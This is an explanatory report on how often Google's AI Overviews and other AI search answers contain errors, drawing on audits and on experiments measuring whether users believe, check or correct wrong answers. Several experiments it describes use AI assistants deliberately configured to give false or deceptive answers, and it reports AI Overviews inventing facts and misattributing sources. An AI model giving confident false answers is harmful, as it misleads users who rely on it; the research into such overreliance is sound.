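# Errors in AI search answers: whether users believe them, check them and seek corrections

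## How an error in an AI search answer can become a belief

An AI search answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a search query, usually based on web pages the search engine has just retrieved and with links to some of them. The most widely seen kind is Google's AI Overview, which appears above the ordinary results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of AI Overviews on medical questions, puts their audience at 2.5 billion people a month. Some AI search answers contain errors. How often they do is a separate question from whether a reader believes an error, acts on it or looks for a better answer.

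### How a search engine writes an answer

In a guide for website owners, Google describes two techniques behind its answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, the ordinary ranking systems fetch relevant, current pages from the search index, and the model writes its response using information from them rather than relying only on its training. In query fan-out, the model generates several related searches and runs them at the same time. A question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds may lead to searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent weeds. The response appears with links to supporting pages. Google's *AI features and your website* says the models continue to find such pages while generating the response, so the links can include pages found after the system began writing.

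The pages cited in an AI search answer are not always ones the user would have found by scrolling down. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries to Google over 40 days in spring 2026. Of the websites the AI Overviews cited, 29.8 percent did not appear in the first-page results for the same query.

Google shows AI Overviews without being asked, when its software rates a generated answer as especially helpful. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery got one for 64.7 percent of queries phrased as questions and 9.5 percent of other queries. In conversational search, the user instead opens a chatbot or a special search mode, asks a question and can ask follow-ups. Google's version is AI Mode. When it began as an experiment, users had to opt in and click to reach it, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025).

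This difference affects whether findings about one group of users apply to the other. People who open a chatbot have chosen to consult one, and they may trust it more than the average searcher does. AI Overviews also reach people who made no such choice, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery suggest that many of them may not realize a machine wrote what they are reading. The distinction is becoming less clear, though. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, and that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users. A month later, Kerns (2026) reported in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that some AI Overviews on desktop now open fully expanded, with a box for a follow-up question that leads into AI Mode.

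### Where errors enter

Some errors in AI search answers come from bad sources. In 2024, soon after AI Overviews reached all American users, people found that Google would answer a question about how many rocks to eat. There was little serious writing on the subject, and the AI Overview linked to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google's explanation at the time, *AI Overviews*, calls such a gap a "data void". It also mentions advice from a discussion forum to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), the British fact-checkers Full Fact ran image searches on stills from misleading videos, including some about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. For at least ten clips, the AI overview failed to identify the content as inauthentic or shared some other false claim about it. In four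 examples, it repeated the false claims that had circulated with the clips on social media.

The model can also misread a good source and give a bad answer. In its 2024 explanation, Google acknowledged a small number of such cases. It also listed misread queries as a cause of errors, where the text may be accurate but doesn't answer the user's question.

Omission is harder to notice, because every sentence in the answer may be true. *Does the Citation Matter?* cites an earlier audit of AI Overviews on baby care and pregnancy, in which the vast majority left out basic medical safeguards. (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery use "omission" for something else: a claim in the answer that the cited pages never mention.)

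AI search answers can also contain invented information. SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes AI Overviews that made up definitions and linked to pages that did not support them. Google said in 2024 that AI Overviews generally do not make things up the way other language models might. In its 2025 document on AI Mode, it acknowledged that the system may, in rare cases, confidently present false information. Unsupported claims, meaning those that the cited pages do not back, made up 11 percent of all claims in the sample of Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, but an unsupported claim may still be true.

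The type of error affects whether a reader can catch it by opening the link. The reader can catch a misreading or an invention, because the page will contradict the answer or not mention the point. If the source itself is wrong, the page will agree with the answer, so opening it won't help. The reader will notice an omission only if the page includes the missing warning and they read far enough to find it.

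### From a wrong answer to a lasting belief

Five things have to happen before an error in an AI search answer does lasting damage to what someone believes. Suppose that people make 10,000 searches, with invented rates at each step:

| Step | Invented rate | Searches remaining |
|---|---|---|
| An AI search answer appears | 50% | 5,000 |
| It is wrong on the point that matters | 10% | 500 |
| The reader accepts it | 50% | 250 |
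| The reader does not check, or checks and misses the error | 80% | 200 |
| The belief lasts, or the reader acts on it | 10% | 20 |

The result is 20 lasting errors in 10,000 searches, or 0.2 percent. If readers accepted wrong answers 90 percent of the time instead of 50, the number of lasting errors would rise only to 36. The final rate in the chain matters far more here because a guess about it could be furthest off. A final rate of 1 percent would leave 2 lasting errors, while 50 percent would leave 100. Even 0.2 percent of a billion searches would be two million lasting errors.

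Each rate in the table applies only to the searches that remain after the previous step, so it is risky to use figures from elsewhere. If 80 percent of all searchers never open a source, most of them saw a correct answer, and people who have just read a wrong one may behave differently. The steps can also depend on each other. A reader who accepts an error without doubt has little reason to check it, and the errors readers are least likely to notice may be small, plausible ones that they forget by the next day.

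Researchers call the third step overreliance when the user accepts a wrong output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. Trust is an attitude that makes reliance more likely, but a person in a hurry may copy an answer they only half trust, and a person who trusts the system may still look elsewhere when the stakes are high.

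Verification, at the fourth step, is any act that tests the answer against something else, such as opening a cited source, running a second search or asking a person. Readers may do this out of routine, even when they don't doubt the answer. Correction-seeking is narrower, because the reader doubts the answer and looks for a better one. Clicks are only a rough measure of both, since a shopper may follow a link to buy something, and a patient's question to a pharmacist doesn't appear in a browsing record.

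### Why readers might accept a wrong answer

The most common explanation is fluency. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users treat polished writing as a sign of reliability, because language models produce true and false statements in the same confident prose. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, expect people to defer to AI most readily when its output is fluent, confident and delivered with little friction, which they call "cognitive surrender". Neither work tests the effect of fluency. The first is a review, and the experiments in the second varied the chatbot's accuracy but not its fluency.

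Users may also believe an AI answer because it seems authoritative. Human experts hedge and sometimes admit that they do not know, which prompts the listener to weigh their advice. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) quotes Shaw as observing that AI gives few such signs of doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues add that citations and a structured layout imitate the look of expert writing. However, in an experiment with 308 participants, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) found that people relied less on incorrect responses when these came with sources. Explanations, meaning the supporting details around an answer, increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses.

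An AI Overview's position may also affect how much it influences beliefs, because it normally comes first and people tend to lean too heavily on the first information they meet, a tendency called anchoring. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on debated health issues, with an AI summary at the top, in the middle or not at all. Seeing a summary moved attitudes toward its stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Placing it at the top instead of the middle had a smaller effect on attitudes, which was clear only for summaries that stressed harms, and no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Anchoring could explain the effect of placement, but so could more people reading what is at the top.

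Accepting an answer also saves effort. Xu, Dash and colleagues draw on the heuristic–systematic model, a theory that people with limited attention judge by shortcuts, and a summary is a convenient shortcut through a page of results. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that when a task demands more time or mental capacity than people have, they may rely on the model's output without checking it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who enjoy effortful thinking did better on the items where the chatbot was wrong. This account would predict that result, but the correlation could have other causes.

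The last explanation is that readers may see nothing that prompts them to think carefully. In the theories of reasoning that Shaw and Nave build on, careful thought starts when a person notices a conflict or feels unsure. An ordinary results page can show two conflicting headlines side by side, but a single paragraph of prose can hide the conflict. The closest test is again the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people relied less on incorrect responses if the explanation contained inconsistencies. However, those inconsistencies were within one response, not between competing web pages.

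### The choice of comparison

Accepting an AI answer is often reasonable. Oumi, an AI company, found the correct answer in about 91 percent of the AI Overviews it assessed on short factual questions, and a person who believes a source with that record will usually be right. Shaw and Nave write that deferring to AI is not inherently irrational and may be the best policy where the system outperforms the person. Ibrahim and colleagues treat underreliance, the rejection of correct answers, as a failure too. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that counting only how often people go along with AI output does not show whether they are following a sensible policy or complying blindly.

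Error adoption means giving or holding a wrong answer because an AI search answer stated it, measured against people who did not see that answer. The comparison is needed because people also make errors after an ordinary search, when they find bad pages or read hastily. Ideally, it would be with what the same person would have believed after an ordinary search. But no one can read the same results page for the first time twice, so experimenters randomly assign people to see the AI answer or not and compare the groups.

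Shaw and Nave's first experiment shows how far the number of wrong answers people follow can overstate the number of errors an AI causes. Participants solved puzzles that invite a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. When it was set to be wrong, participants consulted it on 52.8 percent of puzzles and followed it 79.8 percent of the time when they did, so they followed wrong advice on about 42 percent of these puzzles. But these participants solved 31.5 percent of the same puzzles, compared with 45.8 percent in the group with no chatbot, a difference of only about 14 percentage points. Many of those who followed the wrong advice would evidently have made the same mistake alone. The 14-point difference also doesn't measure the effect of adding an AI answer to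 search, because the comparison group had no search engine. Xu, Dash and colleagues used a closer comparison, a control group that saw a results page without a summary, but they measured opinions on contested issues, not factual errors.

Wrong answers alone can show the harm that errors do, but judging whether the feature leaves people better off requires counting correct answers too. In the invented example, 4,500 readers saw a correct answer, and ordinary results might have misled some of them. If ordinary results would have left 30 lasting errors across the same 5,000 searches, and the correct AI answers left none, then the feature reduced lasting errors from 30 to 20. Whether it helps overall depends on how often its answers are right and how well people manage without them.

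### What each kind of evidence can show

Audits cover the first two steps. Researchers send queries to a search engine, record how often AI search answers appear, and check those answers against known facts or the sources they cite. Audits don't involve readers, so they cannot measure whether anyone believed the answers.

Controlled experiments are the best evidence on whether users accept errors, because random assignment creates comparable groups. But they are less realistic than everyday searches, since the researcher usually picks the question, the participant may not care about it, and the session ends soon after the answer.

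Records of everyday browsing, outside any assigned task, show whether people click a source, search again or stop, but not what they believe. Someone who leaves the page at once may have accepted a false claim, dismissed it or already known the answer. Surveys can cover trust, habits and decisions that leave no trace online, but people may misreport how often they check.

Tests of warnings and corrections come closest to measuring the last step, when an error becomes a lasting belief. Researchers add a warning to the answer, or correct it after people have read it, and see whether people's judgment changes. A single measurement cannot show that the effect lasts, because misinformation can keep shaping people's reasoning after it is corrected (the continued influence effect). Researchers need to measure the belief again days or weeks later to show that it lasts. Surveys are a poor substitute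 because people who still believe an error cannot report it as one.

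## Audits: how often AI search answers are wrong

For one of the largest audits so far, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery took 55,393 queries from Google's daily trending searches in 19 topic categories and ran each one in a browser with no history. The searches produced 7,583 AI Overviews, which typically cited about eight pages each. The researchers then compared the AI Overviews with the pages they cited.

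### Checking answers against the cited pages

The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to rewrite each AI Overview as a list of separate facts that make sense on their own. A single verdict on the whole text would hide one wrong sentence among ten correct ones. One paragraph about the 2026 NFL Draft became 13 claims, including the start time of the first round and the channels showing it. The researchers told the model to leave out opinions, vague statements and advice, so the audit mostly excludes bad advice, such as the suggestion to put glue on pizza.

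The same model then received the claims together with the text of the cited pages, and gave each claim one of five labels:

| Label | What the cited pages do | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | State it directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague | Support it loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (one page gave that time for 2025) |
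| Ambiguous | Disagree with each other | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page had 2023) |
| Incorrect | Contradict it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the plan was to loop around it) |
| Omitted | Never mention it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

Ambiguous, incorrect and omitted claims together made up about 11 percent of the 98,020 claims. Most were omitted claims, which, like the one about tickets, may well be true. Just 41.9 percent of the AI Overviews had support for every claim, but only 2.7 percent had support for fewer than half.

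Two people checked the model's work by hand. Only 24 of 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed another 273 facts. The checkers agreed with the model's label on 98 of 100 claims. However, only 20 of those 100 were labeled "clear", so the check could easily have missed an error rate of a few percent among the almost 83,000 claims with that label in the full audit.

There are two reasons to think 11.0 percent is too high. First, the researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages, so a claim that came from a YouTube video could look unsupported. If every incorrect or omitted claim in an AI Overview that cited such a page was supported, the overall rate would drop to 5.3 percent. Second, Google takes temperatures and forecasts from a live weather feed, and the cited weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. Only 48 percent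 of claims in the Climate category counted as supported, but that category supplied under 2 percent of the AI Overviews, so it can explain less than one percentage point of the total. If the labels are otherwise sound, the true rate is probably between 5 and 11 percent.

Claims were not noticeably better supported when the sources were more credible. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery scored the cited websites from 0 to 1 with an index built from expert and public ratings of credibility. Reuters gets 1 and Facebook about 0.4. The correlation between source quality and support was about 0.045, close to zero. This makes sense because the credibility score depends on which websites Google retrieves, while support depends on what the model then writes. The model can add a detail that appears nowhere in an excellent article, or summarize a poor article faithfully. The researchers conclude that better sources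 alone are unlikely to reduce the number of unsupported claims. The correlation could be stronger across all sources, though, because the index covers only about 60 percent of the cited pages and the check left out social media, where credibility scores are low.

### Checking answers against known facts

The New York Times asked Oumi to test the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with known answers, which OpenAI created to test language models. AI Overviews were accurate 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, according to *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Times report. Between the two tests, Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

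Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview answered 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three pages it cited, one had no opening date, one was inexact about the date, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years. In another case, the AI Overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

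The 91 percent comes from a sample smaller than the number of searches. In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) explains that Oumi kept only AI Overviews whose citations all pointed to specific passages it could locate. That left 1,609 answers from Gemini 3, covering 37 percent of the questions. GPT-5 compared each answer with the SimpleQA answer key, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported every claim. Of these AI Overviews, 39 percent were both correct and fully supported, and another 52 percent gave the correct answer but contained at least one unsupported claim.

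Oumi could compare the two versions of Gemini on only 158 of the same questions. Errors fell from 11 to 6 percent, or by about eight answers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The share of AI Overviews that were correct but included an unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 percent, or by about 30 answers. The Star gives these two figures as shares of the correct answers, but Webb gives them as shares of all 158, which would make them about 42 and 60 percent of the correct answers.

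### Google's objections to the Oumi test

Google said the test had "serious holes". A spokesperson told Ortiz (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*) that the test used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and included questions unlike real searches.

The answer key contains errors. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, estimated that about 3 percent of the benchmark's questions were faulty. If Oumi marked a correct AI Overview wrong on all of these, the true error rate would be about 6 percent instead of 9. The share of faulty questions may be higher. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers cleaned up the benchmark. At one stage they removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12 percent, because the questions were ambiguous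 or the sources conflicted. However, they had already favored questions that leading models got wrong, which would tend to concentrate the faulty ones, so 12 percent is probably too high for the full set.

Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the original and cleaned versions differ by no more than about 3 percentage points. This is a weak defense, because Haas and colleagues deliberately made the final version harder after cleaning it. Correcting the questions and answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, and selecting harder questions then lowered it to 55.6.

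The objection to AI grading is weaker when the grader only has to compare a short answer with a key. Wei and colleagues read 300 responses graded by a ChatGPT model and disagreed with two of the grades. Longer answers are harder to grade. Haas and colleagues found that graders were inconsistent when a response hedged or gave an approximate number. Graders can also err in either direction, so the objection makes the 9 percent figure less certain but doesn't show that it is too high. The objection matters more for Oumi's figures on unsupported claims, which require a harder judgment. Webb describes only one hand check of those judgments in detail, and it covered 25 accurate AI Overviews.

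Google's best objection to Oumi's test is that the questions are unlike real searches. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid". OpenAI's question writers could keep a question for SimpleQA only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got it wrong. As a result, SimpleQA includes a lot of obscure trivia, such as 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Such questions may produce more errors than everyday searches do. But SimpleQA is easier in other ways, because every question has a single answer that never changes, so it cannot catch errors about recent events. The Star describes a man in Toronto who saw a headline that mentioned the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when he had died. The AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death. Oumi's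 test is good evidence that AI Overviews get facts wrong, but the error rate for everyday searches could be higher or lower than 9 percent.

### Chatbots, AI Mode and repeated searches

AI Mode appears to have no comparable public audit. There is more work on chatbots with search, but much of it concerns products that companies have since replaced. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite two examples. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that between 50 and 90 percent of what several models wrote on medical questions was not fully supported by the sources they cited. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2024) found that ChatGPT Search confidently attributed material to the wrong source in most of the cases tested. Auditors have also begun to check video sources, which Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery had to leave out. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had three language models judge each of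 11,943 claims by Gemini 2.5 Pro against the transcript and description of the YouTube video Gemini cited for it.

Audits are also difficult because the same search can produce different answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery compared 17,867 pairs of identical searches made on different days. In 96 percent of pairs, Google showed an AI Overview either both times or neither time. But when both searches produced one, the wording was identical in only 0.06 percent of cases, and on average only about 16 percent of the pages cited in either answer appeared in both. Some of this variation reflects changes in the news between searches. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, also found that identical queries often retrieve quite different sources, and it recommends repeating every query. A single run can still give a fair average over 1,609 answers, but it can't show which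 questions Google will get wrong next time.

### Why the error rates should not be combined

An answer can be unsupported, inaccurate or misleading without having the other two faults. An AI Overview that gave the right year for the Bob Marley Museum but cited only the three flawed pages would be accurate but poorly supported. A faithful summary of a false article is supported but inaccurate. An answer that leaves out a safety warning can be accurate but misleading.

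Even rates with the same name can measure different things. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found 11 percent of claims unsupported, while Oumi found 33 percent. Oumi asked more obscure questions, but it also applied a stricter standard, comparing claims with the particular passages Google linked to, whereas Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used the full text of the pages. Webb acknowledges that Google may draw on other parts of a page or on sources it does not show.

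Error rates also depend on whether an audit counts claims or whole answers. In the audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 11 percent of claims lacked support, but 58 percent of AI Overviews contained at least one such claim. Oumi's 9 percent is a share of whole answers, judged only on the fact the question asked for, so an answer with the right year and two invented details would count as correct. An average of the 11 percent and the 9 percent would have no clear meaning.

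To judge whether an answer is misleading, auditors must consider how readers will interpret it. ADM+S, an Australian research center, looked for misleading claims in AI Overviews about conspiracy theories, and *Does the Citation Matter?* scores medical answers separately for source quality, support and accuracy. Small changes in scoring can greatly affect the results. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems for deception in conversation and found that changing the judge or the standard of evidence could change which system ranked higher.

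### How often AI Overviews appear

The number of errors people see also depends on how often Google shows an AI Overview, and estimates of this vary widely. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 queries taken from real users' searches. The Pew Research Center used browsing records shared by a panel of people, and Agarwal and Sen ran a field experiment.

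| Searches | Date | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's browsing panel | March 2025 | About 18% |
| Real users' queries (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Agarwal and Sen's field experiment | Early 2026 | About 42% |
| Trending queries (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery) | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Trending queries phrased as questions (same audit) | March–April 2026 | 64.7% |

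Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of queries. About half of the trending searches were about sports, and many were just two words, such as a name. Only 3.4 percent of two-word searches produced an AI Overview, compared with 58.1 percent of searches with six or more words. Google also says it holds back AI Overviews on rapidly changing topics, and trending searches are often about the day's news. Grossman and colleagues also found a low rate for trending queries, 8.1 percent.

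Questions made up under 8 percent of the searches by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery. At the rates they found for questions and other queries, 59 percent of searches would have to be questions to reach the 42 percent in the field experiment. So the number of questions alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Grossman and colleagues tested the effect of phrasing more directly by turning 1,000 questions into keywords, such as "When was the first cell phone call made" into "first cell phone call". The share with an AI Overview fell only from 86.2 to 76.5 percent, which suggests that what people want to know matters more than whether they phrase it as a question.

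This may also explain why two studies disagree about politics. Grossman and colleagues got AI Overviews for 93.8 percent of their political queries, while Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery got them for 7.5 percent of trending searches in the politics category. Timing matters too, since Google expanded AI Overviews considerably during 2025. The browsing panel and the field experiment have an advantage in estimating what ordinary users see because real people chose the searches, although the panel's figure is now old.

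### Millions of wrong answers an hour

The Star reports that AI Overviews provide "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The calculation starts from the more than 5 trillion searches Google handles a year, or about 570 million an hour. If every search produced an AI Overview and 9 percent of the Overviews were wrong, users would get about 51 million wrong answers an hour.

But many searches don't produce an AI Overview, as Ortiz notes. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumes that half do and calculates 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour. The figure would be about 22 million an hour if the share were 42 percent, as in the field experiment, and about 7 million if it were 13.7 percent, as for trending searches. If the true error rate were 6 percent instead of 9, each of these estimates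 would fall by a third.

All of these versions apply an error rate from SimpleQA to every Google search. Many searches are for a website, a product or an opinion, and have no single correct answer. Nobody knows the error rate for the rest, so "millions an hour" is a plausible guess at the scale.

It is also a count of wrong answers, not of false beliefs, so it includes answers that users scroll past or already know are wrong. The man who asked about Hulk Hogan had good reason not to believe Google's wrong answer, because he had already seen the news story and found a Daily Mail headline contradicting the AI Overview just below it.

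### The comparison with ordinary search results

None of these audits compares the error rate of AI Overviews with that of ordinary top results. Oumi's test doesn't show whether users would have found better answers without AI Overviews, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* covers both features on 1,508 baby care and pregnancy queries, but featured snippets aren't ordinary results either, since Google also selects those answers and displays them in a separate box.

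Researchers comparing the sources used by AI search and ordinary search have found mixed results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery gave the websites cited in AI Overviews an average credibility score of 0.73, against 0.65 for the first page of results. Social media and similar platforms supplied 14 percent of the links in AI Overviews and 41 percent of those on the first page. But they found no clear difference in credibility with another measure, based on how news sites link to each other. Grossman and colleagues found that ordinary search was more likely to return government and educational websites, and that AI search relied on less credible sources for sensitive queries.

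Better sources would not settle the matter, since source quality was only weakly related to support. Ordinary search results also have no single error rate, because what people learn from them depends on which pages they open and how carefully they read.

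## Experiments: whether readers take over wrong answers

Search results could sway people's judgment before language models wrote any of them. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) cite 2015 experiments in which biased rankings shifted voting preferences by up to 80 percent in some demographic groups. They tested boxes that give a direct answer above the results, like the featured snippets Google introduced in 2014. American participants read about two candidates in an Australian election, and the box might call one of them "the better candidate". These boxes shifted voting preferences by as much as 38.6 percent. Search results can also affect answers to factual questions. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people were less likely to answer a question correctly when the results favored incorrect information. In *Featured Snippets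 and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements*, Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) asked 96 people whether certain medical treatments work, and found that correct snippets improved their decisions while incorrect ones made them worse. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found that users tended to adopt a snippet's reasoning as well as its stance on debated topics such as school uniforms.

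### A wrong AI Overview on a health question

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment that most resembles an ordinary Google search. The researchers recruited 261 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked each of them one of three questions: whether antioxidants help with female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction (pulling on the spine) helps with low back pain. According to Cochrane reviews of the medical evidence, only melatonin works. Participants could type any query and open any result before answering yes or no.

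One group saw ten plain links, and another saw an AI Overview above the links. The researchers had told the model to give the wrong answer whenever someone sought a direct answer to the health question. Of the people shown the overview, 43.2 percent answered correctly, compared with 65.9 percent of those shown only links. Each group had fewer than 90 people, so the true gap could plausibly be between about 8 and 37 percentage points.

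That gap directly measures how often people adopted the error, because it excludes mistakes they would have made with ordinary results. About a third of the plain-links group got the question wrong with no AI involved. The gap may still understate how persuasive a wrong answer is to someone who reads it, because the model's instruction applied only to attempts to get a direct answer. People who searched for something more general may never have seen the error.

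The planted error's effect varied by topic. Only nine of the 85 people who got the melatonin question answered it wrongly, across all groups, even though most of them had an AI Overview set up to deny that melatonin helps. One possible reason is that the other search results contradicted a false "no" more often than a false "yes". Snippets that said only yes were about twice as common as snippets that said only no, and participants strongly preferred them, with 56 percent of first clicks going to a yes-only snippet and 1.8 percent to a no-only one. A false "yes" about antioxidants or traction would have had support from the rest of the page. But with only about 29 people per topic in each group, this explanation is a guess.

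People were also less likely to open a search result when they had an AI Overview: 64.2 percent opened at least one, compared with 85.2 percent in the plain-links group. Of the 81 people in the AI Overview group, 46 answered wrongly and 29 had opened nothing, so at least 17 people opened a page and still got the answer wrong.

Across the whole experiment, people who opened at least one result were right 62.0 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent for those who opened none. Bink and colleagues looked for this pattern only after their main results had surprised them. It doesn't show that opening pages makes people more accurate, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful. The plain-links group also clicked more and faced no planted error, but this explains little of the gap. If people who clicked and people who didn't had been equally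 accurate within each group, the gap would have been about 4 points instead of 22.

A third group of 92 people had the same misleading AI Overview plus a chatbot, which the researchers call a copilot. It refused to answer the health question itself but coached people in judging sources, for example by recommending lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what other sources say. All but three people used it, for about three minutes on average, and 52.2 percent of the group answered correctly. That was 14 percentage points below the plain-links group. The difference could be chance, but the test does not show that the copilot group "matched" the plain-links group, as Bink and colleagues write. The copilot group's lead of nine points over people with the AI Overview alone could also be chance.

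Only 42.4 percent of the copilot group opened any result, possibly because the copilot took up time they would otherwise have spent reading. Some participants found it exasperating, and one told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

### Checking when a second look is easy

Bink and colleagues gave people ten other results to compare with the AI answer. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an older experiment that gave 90 people either a search engine or an AI tool that answered in prose, with no links or other results to compare. The researchers ran it in spring 2023 with GPT-3.5, so it is evidence about how people treated an early and much weaker tool.

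Participants used either an AI tool or a search engine to choose which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length, for use in a delivery business. On four easy comparisons, 95.3 percent of choices with the AI tool were correct and 92.3 percent with the search engine, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI users took about half as long. The last comparison included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On this comparison, 47 percent of the AI users chose correctly, against 93 percent of the search engine users.

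The AI users were less discerning than the 47 percent figure suggests. The model's answer depended on how the query was worded. Of the 51 AI users, the 24 who received accurate information all chose the right car, and the 27 who received wrong information all chose the wrong one. None of the 27 asked again about a vehicle or a measurement after the wrong response. Most of those misled by a single query had pasted in the whole question. Eleven people who split it into four or more queries all got accurate figures, though they did not necessarily suspect an error.

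The experiment does not show that everyone believes everything an AI tool tells them, because participants could check an answer only by querying the same tool again and earned a flat $4 whether they chose well or badly. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that some may have thought their job was to report the tool's answer. In a follow-up experiment, more people queried the tool again when it highlighted doubtful figures.

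In a newer study, participants could check an AI assistant's answers against the original source. Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, had 917 people answer three rounds of three questions about YouTube videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. The videos lasted less than a minute in some groups and one to five minutes in others. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant that had access to them. For one set of participants, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible false answers in the last round without warning.

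In the last round, people with the deceiving assistant answered without watching the passage they needed 45 percent of the time for short videos and 60 percent of the time for long ones. Only about 20 percent of those answers were right, compared with about half when people without an assistant skipped the passage. According to Møller and colleagues, up to 51.3 percent of people in the long-video group accepted the false output without checking it.

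With the deceiving assistant, people who watched the passage did much better than those who did not. Their accuracy was 9.4 points lower than that of people without an assistant for short videos and 5.1 points lower for long ones. Among people who had not watched it, accuracy was 29.1 and 32.5 points lower. As with the clicks on health pages, people chose whether to watch, so the difference reflects both the effect of checking and the kind of person who checks.

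A minority became suspicious. For short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant passage in 7.9 percent of cases with the helpful assistant and 15.7 percent with the deceiving one. For long videos, the figures were 9.9 and 13.8 percent. The two helpful rounds may have made people less wary. Over the three rounds they relied on the assistant more and watched less, and Møller and colleagues stress that their results concern trust people had already built up. The design is realistic in this respect, because people who use AI search have usually had many good answers before they get a bad one.

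### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

A test that counts only right answers doesn't distinguish between admitting ignorance and confidently stating something false, which is an important difference when studying beliefs. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI answers make people less willing to suspend judgment by saying "I don't know".

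The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that few web pages mention, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6 percent. The researchers repeated the experiment with saved AI answers to rule out technical failures, and the figures were 44 and 3 percent.

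The other three experiments also tested the effect of payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| How the AI advice appeared | Pay for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
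| On request, with a reminder of the pay at each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with a reminder of the pay at each question | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Without being asked for | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Without being asked for | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

(The reminders appeared only for people who could earn the pay.)

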